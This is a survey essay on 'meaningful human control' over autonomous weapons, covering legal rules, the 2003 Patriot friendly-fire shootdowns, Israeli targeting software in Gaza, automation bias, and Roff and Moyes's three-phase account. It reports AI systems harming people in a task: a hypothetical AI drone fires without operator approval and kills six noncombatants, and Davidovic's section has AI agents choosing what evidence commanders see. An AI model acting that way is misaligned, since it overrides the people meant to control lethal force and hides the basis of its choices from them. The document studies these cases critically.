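# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: what the competing accounts require

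## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The demand for "meaningful human control" is that people keep enough control over such a weapon for its use to count as a human decision, one for which people can answer. Governments, campaigners and scholars have argued since 2013, mainly at United Nations talks in Geneva, over how much control is enough and what kind is needed. In November 2026 the talks produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty but gave experts two more years to draft an instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

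### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces. It classifies a weapon by how its targets are chosen, so a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks what it strikes. Most of the debate therefore concerns three "critical functions": identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them.

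Under the directive, a weapon is still only "semi-autonomous" if software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, ranks the ones an operator has selected and times the shot, provided that an operator chose the individual target or the "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches for them one at a time, it is hard to say whether the operator's original choice still covers what the drones hit.

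A second vocabulary describes where the human stands relative to "the loop", the cycle that runs from finding a target to firing at it. A human *in* the loop must approve each engagement. The weapons on the Reaper, an armed drone that British crews fly remotely, fire only on the crew's command. A human *on* the loop supervises a weapon that engages by itself, and can override it. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, can detect, track and fire automatically, but the crew can stop it. It has this automatic mode because a missile may leave no time for a person to approve each burst. A human *off* the loop can neither approve nor override an engagement after launch. The standard example is the SMArt 155, an artillery round with its own sensors. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) explains that a commander decides where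 the round will search. The sensors look for anything in that area that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first match.

The two vocabularies do not match exactly. Phalanx counts as autonomous under the American definition even though a human supervises it, because it fires without waiting for that person's approval. The SMArt 155 is harder to classify. The directive treats "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if the troops using them follow procedures that make it likely the sensor will view only targets they have already selected. The same round would then seem to be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a tank column they have located, but autonomous when they fire it at a valley that may contain tanks.

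### The rules of war

The debate relies on a few rules from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Distinction* requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule on *precautions in attack*, in Article 57 of the Protocol, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take constant care to spare civilians, do what is feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

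Each of these rules depends on circumstances that a sensor may not register. A truck can be a military objective in the morning and a civilian vehicle by the afternoon. Civilian vehicles in a war zone also have warm engines, just as armoured vehicles do, so a weapon that searches for a heat signature could, as Article 36 pointed out, strike a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Better sensors might one day resolve that worry.

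They would not answer a second argument, which Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) makes about proportionality. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. Commanders have to make a moral judgement, and the law develops as people make, defend and dispute these judgements. On this view, the rules draw their authority from people who could break them and choose not to. A machine would not be making that choice, however accurate its outputs were. The argument rests on a view of what law is, and it will not persuade a reader who thinks the law's purpose is to keep civilians alive.

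Article 36 conceded in 2013 that existing law does not explicitly forbid autonomous weapons or require human control over each attack. Heather Roff, a political theorist, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, nonetheless find the requirement implied. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), they infer that the drafters of Article 57 meant humans to exercise judgement in each attack, because it addresses people who plan or decide. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, reads the same body of law differently in an essay for the Modern War Institute. She argues that every weapon must comply with the law, but that if a weapon passes legal review, little suggests that human control is a further legal duty. The Protocol's wording fits Roff and Moyes's inference, but its drafters had little reason to write in any other way in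 1977, so the wording alone cannot settle whether the law requires human control.

How these duties apply depends on what counts as a single attack. The Protocol counts any violent act against an opponent as an attack, even a defensive one, and the duties apply to each attack. An attack may include several strikes on several objects, but the law does not specify how close together those objects must be or how long an attack may last. Roff and Moyes warn that if a weapon can roam over a wide area for hours and strike whatever fits a profile, its users may be tempted to describe the whole mission as one attack. A commander could then discharge the legal duties once, at the start, with very little idea of what the weapon would meet, and the force could still truthfully say that it had complied with the law.

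The last rule, Article 36 of the Protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, obliges states to review each new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its directive also requires legal reviews. A weapon can pass such a review if it can be used lawfully, even if some attacks with it would be unlawful. The campaigners doubt that states can carry out even this limited review for some weapons they already own. Article 36 (2014) reported that neither the makers of sensor-fused rounds like the SMArt 155 nor the states that field them had published which civilian objects might match the target profiles.

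### The 2013 formulation

*Killer Robots*, which Article 36 published in April 2013, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. It criticised an inconsistency in British policy. A defence minister had just assured the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. But in its 2011 doctrine, the Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. The government could hold both positions because "human control" had no fixed meaning. Even the most autonomous weapon anyone envisages has a human who sets some parameters of its mission, and Article 36 added "meaningful" to rule out such minimal control.

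Article 36 listed three requirements, a list it did not present as complete. The first is adequate contextual information. The operator and the others who plan an attack need to know about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's immediate and later effects there, and why any specific object has been proposed as a target. The second is a positive action by a human operator to initiate the attack. The third is that the people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome. All three apply to *individual attacks*. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 holds that control stops being meaningful once a weapon moves through a series of attacks that each require fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

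Trabucco objects to every element. She argues that the information requirement adds nothing because the law already requires information, and that requiring a positive action loses the speed that makes autonomy worth having. Accountability, she argues, comes after the event and has no effect on how the weapon behaves.

Her second objection seems to read too much into the text. Article 36 asks for a human act to start an *attack*, not to approve every shot, and a commander who fires a sensor-fused round into a small, well-understood area arguably performs one. Looking back on the concept for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff insists that it never meant physical control over a weapon, which nobody has had over an arrow or a shell in flight. Roff and Moyes reasonably answer the complaint about accountability by saying that people who expect to face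 consequences behave differently beforehand. The first objection is the strongest, because commanders do already need information about what they attack. But Article 36 adds the demand to know why this object, out of everything in view, became a target, which matters far more when software chose it.

Masoud Zamani, an international lawyer, makes a different complaint in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Zamani writes that the 2013 paper uses the phrase in two ways, first as a standard that attacks should meet and then to define a class of forbidden weapons. The second use caught on. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.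 With that definition, banning the weapons and requiring the control amount to the same thing, and a weapons designer learns nothing from either until someone says what the control consists of.

The phrase also became less specific about what humans should control as its use spread. By November 2013 Human Rights Watch (2013) was calling for meaningful human control "over targeting and kill decisions". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that others used the phrase without saying what was to be controlled, so that it could refer to the weapon, its critical functions or individual attacks. These are different demands, because a navy may have complete control over a missile as equipment, with secure storage, thorough testing and a reliable self-destruct, and still have little idea what it will hit in a given attack.

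### Two premises, and a wide middle

Roff and Moyes find two premises behind the various wordings of the demand for human control. The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Article 36 made the same point in 2013 with the example of a weapon that roams at will and kills without reporting back, which it thought no state would defend. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise substantive control. Article 36's example was an operator who presses the button each time a light comes on.

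The second premise explains why terms like "in the loop" and "off the loop" cannot settle the argument. The person watching the light is in the loop, since nothing fires unless they press the button, but they have no real control. Someone off the loop may have a good deal of control if they know the weapon, know the ground and have limited the search to a few minutes over empty desert. But the premises exclude only the two extremes. Nearly every weapon that armies want lies between them, and Roff and Moyes say openly that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs to be defined. According to Roff, Moyes privately called the phrase a political concept, designed to bring states to the negotiating table.

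### Who answers for the harm

One reason for wanting human control is the fear of a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Trabucco gives an example set in the near future. A Reaper drone fitted with AI detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It requests permission to strike, but with three seconds left the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without having received either approval or refusal, and six noncombatants die.

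The operator never gave the order. The planner who sent the drone had authorised strikes only in remote areas, and the drone was in one. The developers wrote software that could treat silence as permission, but they did not choose this target and were nowhere near the battle. Each of them contributed something and has a plausible excuse. Trabucco calls this the problem of "many hands". It differs slightly from a true gap, in which nobody is at fault.

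The law of command responsibility does not obviously help, because it makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control, and a machine cannot commit a crime. Roff and Moyes note the view that a commander could be guilty of recklessness at most, and they say international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. They propose treating autonomous weapons strictly as tools, so that whoever controls an attack is responsible for it. This closes the responsibility gap only if someone actually controlled the attack. If nobody did, naming a responsible officer in advance creates a scapegoat and abandons the fairness that the idea of a responsibility gap was meant to protect.

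### When, by what connection, by whom

The competing accounts of meaningful human control are largely answers to three questions, all of which the drone case raises. Temporal accounts address the first, which is when humans must exercise control. In the drone case, the question is whether someone had to exercise control in the last fifteen seconds or whether the limits the planner set hours earlier could have been enough. The second question is how a human decision must be connected to what the weapon does. The operator was at the controls, but the operator's deliberation had no influence on the shot, and causal accounts try to specify what sort of influence would have been enough. The third question is who must exercise control. Layered accounts divide control among levels, such as designers, commanders, operators and oversight institutions, and try to specify what control each must have.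 An author may answer more than one of these questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

Roff and Moyes describe their proposal as "three-layered", which can mislead because the layers are the periods before, during and after the fighting. Their account is therefore primarily temporal, and Roff's later phrase, "temporal layering", is clearer.

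## Operators who approve what a machine proposes: Patriot missiles and targeting software

In March 2003 an American crew in Kuwait faced something close to Article 36's hypothetical case of an operator who fires each time a light comes on. The crew ran a battery of Patriots, surface-to-air missiles whose software sorts whatever the radar tracks into aircraft, ballistic missiles and other types, and shows each object as a symbol on a screen. A person can prevent a Patriot battery from firing in either of its modes, because semi-automatic mode requires an operator to authorise the shot and automatic mode lets an operator stop it. Yet within two weeks Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

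### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed the jet's pilot and navigator (Ministry of Defence, *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed*, 2003).

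The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many faults that the RAF's board of inquiry found. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not challenge the aircraft in the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not received the settings. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about what else was in the air.

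The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had a minute, which is a long time in air defence, and the power to hold fire, but no reason to do so. Their one check seemed to confirm the symbol on the screen, but it was hardly independent, because the software already counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

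### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready again. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes this arrangement in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

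On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it switched on its seeker, detected a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

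U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that operators at two batteries and a command centre each mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre then ordered a launch. The two accounts differ on whether anyone gave an order to fire and whether the radar had picked up the aircraft or a phantom. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

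Both versions are a problem for anyone who relies on a human veto. In Hawley's version, the safeguard that commanders had just added set off the launch, because the officer did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in. In Central Command's version, three groups of people checked one another and were all wrong. Extra approvers add little protection if they all read the output of the same kind of system.

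### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

In 2005 the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war, at least eight of them successfully. Over the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the two friendly aircraft are added to the nine missiles, 18 percent of Patriot's engagements were against its own side. But two fatal errors in 41,000 flights is also an error rate of about one in 20,000. (The sum is rough, since many flights never passed near a Patriot, and crews saw other false targets that they did not shoot at.)

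Both figures describe the same performance. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very low rate of misclassification accounted for a large share of the engagements. An operator who trusted the system whenever it proposed firing would have been right nine times out of eleven, which is enough to build a habit of trust. The screen offered little help in recognising the other two cases. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

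As a first, blunter remedy after White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A human again had to decide on every launch. The restriction also took Patriot "out of the fight", in Hawley's words, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

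Other changes were meant to supply what the crews had lacked. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radio links for battalion headquarters and software that better identified and classified objects. The head of the RAF's Strike Command asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. American instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, using cases like those of 2003. Hawley adds that training did not get substantially longer, and that crews still made the same sort of mistakes when tests of new software departed from the script.

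### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that Patriot was typical. They used public sources to catalogue the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems from around the world. They also examined four systems that had brought down the wrong aircraft. Besides Patriot, these were the American Aegis system, which destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988; the Buk missile system, which brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014; and the Tor-M1, which an Iranian crew used to shoot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020.

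Bode and Watts found that decades of modest upgrades had turned operators from controllers into supervisors. The supervisor's job is minimal but "impossibly complex". Operators have almost nothing to do for hours, then must judge within seconds whether the software has made a mistake in a task they no longer practise themselves. Several of the short-range systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become meaningless in some situations. They add that states, by accepting this in practice, have set an informal standard for how little a human needs to do, while their diplomats in Geneva debate a formal one.

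Bode and Watts propose replacing that standard with three conditions that operators should meet at the moment of use. Operators should understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses; understand the situation around them; and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice, for instance by consulting sources other than its own output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three, even though it had a minute rather than the "few seconds" that Bode and Watts give as typical for Patriot.

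Bode and Watts chose the four cases because each had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often operators catch an error. The catalogue relies partly on manufacturers' publicity, as Bode and Watts acknowledge, and the rules under which crews actually fire are mostly secret. The four cases also do not all involve too much trust in a machine. In 1988 the instruments aboard the USS Vincennes showed the airliner's movements correctly, and the crew disregarded them. The Iranian crew in 2020 was probably operating in manual mode, as Bode and Watts infer. It had about ten seconds, had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles and could not reach its superiors. Bode and Watts argue that blaming "human error" hides how much the equipment shaped the choice. That is fair, but a frightened crew with ten seconds and a manually operated launcher might have made the same mistake.

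Their finding about supervision does not depend on those two cases. American law has long required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal force. In Hawley's experience, this requirement had little effect on how the Army built or operated such systems, and people considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

### Targeting software in Gaza

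A decision-support system recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. Because no weapon fires by itself, the system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, although some authors would extend the demand for meaningful human control to it. The best-known examples are tools that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender marks individual people.

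Most of what the public knows about how officers reviewed these recommendations comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. It draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to Common Dreams. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without checking the raw intelligence behind them. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, to make sure the person was male. Abraham reported that the officers knew the system erred in about 10 percent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

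The IDF rejects this account. A spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) called Lavender a database that helps analysts, not a list of people eligible for attack. He said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It also told the *Washington Post*, whose report the NZ Herald carried, that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a "human-led process" more accurate.

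These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is. They may conflict less about the reviews, because the IDF describes what its directives require and Abraham's sources describe what they say officers did. Both could be true if officers skipped the independent analysis that the directives demand. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the software and found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

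If the officers' account is right, the review was too narrow as well as too short. Checking that a target is male can catch only the errors in which the software has marked a woman. It would miss the kind of mistake Abraham describes, in which the software marks a man because of the people he knows. The officer could have refused, and the approval was a real human act, but the target's sex did not settle whether the target was lawful. The human's causal share, the part of the variation in outcomes that comes from the person and not the machine, would have been very small.

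The pace also appears to have been a choice. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) puts the number of people Lavender recommended at 37,000. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours. A 10 percent error rate would leave some 3,700 people wrongly marked. At 20 minutes each, the work would have taken about 12,300 hours, or roughly six working weeks for 50 analysts. The article says the tools could be a useful starting point if there were enough analysts to investigate each recommendation further. A Patriot crew cannot take that extra time when a missile is a minute away.

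### Why people defer

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily *automation bias*, and they have produced it in non-military experiments. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. All of them had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the computer noticed about 59 percent of the events it failed to point out, while students without one noticed about 97 percent of the same events. Some students also followed the computer's advice when the gauges plainly contradicted it.

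In a more recent experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little deferred to it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Neither experiment tested trained crews under fire, so their figures should not be applied to Patriot crews, but the second gives some hope that education can help.

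The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more pessimistic. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an essay for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Schwarz describes three limits on human control, one of them cognitive. People working with machines can reason deliberately, but they tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which plays down doubt and ignores missing evidence. Faster and more autonomous systems strengthen this tendency.

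The *epistemic* limit concerns what anyone can know about the basis of a recommendation. Software takes in only what someone has turned into data, and it handles fixed categories, such as chairs or cats, better than relations between people, such as friendship or enmity. If Abraham's account is accurate, Lavender illustrates this problem, because membership of an armed group is such a relation. Even the software's engineers may be unable to understand its calculations. The *temporal* limit arises because militaries want autonomy for its speed, which shortens the time in which a person could intervene. Schwarz adds that software which predicts and recommends also creates urgency by presenting its output as something to act on.

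### Time, information and training

Giving operators more time, better displays and proper training would help with some weapons more than others. No display can make six seconds long enough for careful thought, so Schwarz's temporal limit holds for the fastest defences, and any real control over them has to come from earlier decisions, such as where and when to switch the system to automatic. In Gaza, where the software was proposing names and buildings, commanders could have slowed the process down.

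The evidence is strongest for giving operators better information. The RAF's board concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, and that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. These are ordinary engineering problems, and they count against treating the Patriot shootings as proof that human supervision must fail, as Bode and Watts come close to doing. However, Hawley points to a deeper design fault. Automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the software's next action, so a better-informed crew would still have had only crude ways to act on what it knew.

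It is harder to judge whether training would help. Schwarz concedes that training and experience might overcome the cognitive limit, but doubts that people can form an accurate mental model of an AI system. Hawley worries that even with simpler software, operators can't stay alert for long when nothing happens. The general who asked his laboratory to study the shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also worries that the moments when an operator has to step in are difficult to simulate because they are rare and strange.

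Hawley cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as places where crews do stay wary as a matter of culture. He wrote in 2017 that Patriot units did not belong on that list. Warships can fail too. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, and that both of the jet's crew ejected safely. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, Navy investigators blamed, among other things, too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Training evidently matters, but its benefits are easy to lose, and Bode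 and Watts seem right to call it necessary but "not a panacea".

### When an agent decides what to look at

These remedies assume that a person can see what the machine was asked and roughly what evidence it used. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents will undermine that assumption. (The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.) These agents are built on large language models. They take a goal in plain language, break it into smaller tasks, use other tools to carry out those tasks, and adjust the plan as they go.

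The philosopher Jovana Davidovic gives the example of a commander who says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. With older software, someone would have had to program that goal in advance, but an AI agent can start at once. It may redirect a drone, choose which of two conflicting reports to believe and settle how much certainty is enough, and it decides when to consult a human. Davidovic calls these abilities initiative and interpretation, and argues that they make agents useful but also move the important judgements away from the commander.

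Davidovic thinks everyone should accept at least that human judgement counts only if it helps to explain why this target was struck and not another. How the data were selected and weighed mostly explains that choice. If a software agent did the selecting and weighing, a commander who approves the result has contributed too little. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer passed on the incriminating evidence and left out a solid alibi. The officer's omission explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. The philosopher Nathan Wood makes a stronger claim, that such software can take over its user's will.

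How much of this is already happening is uncertain. Davidovic cites the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". But Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's prominent system for fusing battlefield data, has a language model at its core. Davidovic also points to the American use of language models in the 2026 war on Iran, and cites news reports that a preliminary investigation found the United States at fault for a strike on an Iranian school and that Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon what role AI had played. Those questions do not establish that AI chose the target, and the case cannot yet support conclusions as firmly as the Patriot inquiries can.

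The prosecutor comparison is weaker than it seems, because commanders have always depended on staff who decide what reaches their desk, and few people would say that this removes judgement from their decisions. The agent differs from staff in that no person chose what to leave out. Davidovic considers whether the intentions of the people who designed and tested the agent could stand in for that choice, and answers that its plans change too much with context and memory for those intentions to explain a particular strike. Only another AI could supervise the agent live, because the volume of data is so great.

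That last point is convincing for the whole stream of data but less so for a single strike. An officer with half an hour could ask to see what the agent had discarded about one truck and check the original footage. The software would need to have kept that material, and the officer would need to think of asking, which the prosecutor in the example had no reason to do. A standing rule that someone must review the discarded evidence before each strike would help with that, though it would slow strikes somewhat.

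Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and recommends that governments stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it can no longer serve that purpose. Instead, they should demand tougher testing, build in some rules that the language model does not interpret, and limit how far removed a human judgement may be from the strike it is supposed to govern.

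## Control before, during and after fighting: Roff and Moyes's three phases

Davidovic proposes limiting how far a human judgement may be from the strike it governs, but doesn't say where the limit should fall. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes had given an answer ten years earlier, in their briefing paper for delegates to the UN talks of April 2016. They argued that people must apply fresh judgement to each attack. Most of the paper describes what has to happen before and after an attack for that judgement to be worth anything.

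### Four elements of control

Roff and Moyes begin with technology in general before turning to weapons. They treat any technology as a tool for turning a user's intention into an outcome in a particular setting, and name four elements that strengthen the user's control.

The first requirement is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. A predictable weapon behaves as expected within known limits. A reliable one keeps doing so, and its designers have made sure a malfunction does not become a catastrophe. Transparency means a user can find out what goals the system was pursuing and how it arrived at its output. The interface should suit its actual users, not "an ideal user in a lab".

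The second element is accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the setting in which it will operate. People need to know the setting even when the technology is very consistent. A heat-seeking round may work the same way every time, but nobody can predict what it will hit in a valley they have not looked at.

The third element is timely human action and the potential for timely intervention. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant. There must also be some means of intervening later, but Roff and Moyes allow this to be "another system, process, or human", and they say that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. No person can act in picoseconds, so this cannot require a human veto over every shot. A few lines later, however, they write that the key is for some person to be capable of intervening,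 and they do not reconcile the two statements. Article 36 (2016) includes judgement as well, wording the element as "timely human judgement and action".

The fourth is accountability "to a certain standard". It falls first on the person who most directly connected the information to the weapon and then on the organisations that produced the system.

Roff and Moyes set no minimum for any of the four. They say that how much of each is enough is a political choice, so a government could endorse the whole list and still field almost any weapon. Their one firm rule is in their account of attacks.

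### The three phases

The phase before hostilities covers design, acquisition and training. Roff and Moyes cite scientists who restrained their own fields, such as the biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but they doubt that weapons designers will build in human control unless outsiders demand it. Designers do not yet know what form of control to build, because there is no agreement on one. Roff and Moyes's most concrete request for this phase is that every weapon come with guidance and limits on where forces may use it, since its behaviour is predictable only in settings that people understand.

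During hostilities, a commander applies the weapon and the guidance to a particular place and time. The commander has to weigh what the weapon should achieve against the risk of unwanted outcomes. Weighing these becomes harder if the weapon is less predictable, the surroundings are more complex, the area is wider or the period is longer.

Accountability after the fighting matters when control before and during it has failed. Roff compares autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines and detect divers. A dolphin cannot commit a crime, but its handler can fail to train it or care for it, and a commander could be held accountable for a similar dereliction of duty with a weapon. The comparison fits careless preparation better than a bad decision in the field.

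The 2003 shooting down of a Tornado shows why the three phases need to be considered together. Most of the faults that the RAF's board found, from the software's criteria to the crew's training, arose before the one minute the crew had to decide whether to fire, so examining only that minute would have missed them. Roff and Moyes say that accountability should also extend to the organisations behind a weapon, but they do not explain how to divide it among the people in them.

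### Why the tactical level decides

Armed forces distinguish between the strategic level (the aims of a war), the operational level (campaigns) and the tactical level (particular engagements). Roff and Moyes require control at "the lowest level at which human legal judgment must be applied", which they take to be the tactical level. A general who approves a campaign, however carefully, does not meet this requirement. They conclude that an autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to, and that each attack must be subject to human legal judgment.

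Roff and Moyes rely partly on their inference from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Their other reason is that when a decision covers more ground and more time, the person making it knows less about any one place. They want the demand for human control to counteract the temptation to call a whole mission one attack.

The point about information is the stronger of the two. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, notes that when Article 57 was being drafted, Switzerland and Austria thought its duties could realistically fall only on the higher levels of command, which is nearly the opposite of Roff and Moyes's view. Most states now reject any fixed restriction by rank. The British military manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers, provided that they have some discretion over how to carry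 out the attack. So the law does not disqualify generals because of their rank. Ignorance of the target might disqualify them, but a general watching live footage of a building may know more about it than a lieutenant two streets away.

### How large is an attack?

Roff and Moyes's rule depends on where one attack ends and the next begins, and they acknowledge that the law does not settle this. A hypothetical case shows how much this boundary matters.

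Suppose a weapon attacks anything that matches the profile of an armoured vehicle, and sometimes misidentifies a tractor as one. Reconnaissance has just found six tanks and no civilians within a kilometre of a point in a valley. The commander sets the weapon to search that circle for ten minutes. A tractor moving at 30 kilometres an hour can cover five kilometres in that time, so the commander needs to know about farm vehicles within six kilometres of the centre, an area of about 113 square kilometres. Getting that information is feasible, and on most readings the ten-minute search is one attack.

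If the weapon searches the same circle for two hours, a tractor could arrive from 60 kilometres away, so the area the commander needs to know about grows to about 11,700 square kilometres, roughly a hundred times its previous size. Widening the search to a radius of 20 kilometres increases that area to about 20,100 square kilometres and takes in villages that the reconnaissance never covered. If the weapon searches a whole province for three days, the commander knows little more than that there are tanks somewhere in it.

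If an "attack" means one cluster of targets at one time, the weapon breaks the rule when it leaves the first tanks and finds others by itself. If it means the whole mission, even the three-day search follows the rule because a human ordered it, and the only remaining objection is the requirement for accurate information. One could fix the rule by limiting an attack to the area and period for which the commander's information remains accurate. This would fit Roff and Moyes's reasons, but the limit would then come from the information, and the word "attack" would add little.

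A simpler case from Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in the law of war, appears in the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024). At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander activates it again, against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. The commander has activated the weapon twice, but the number of attacks depends on how "attack" is defined.

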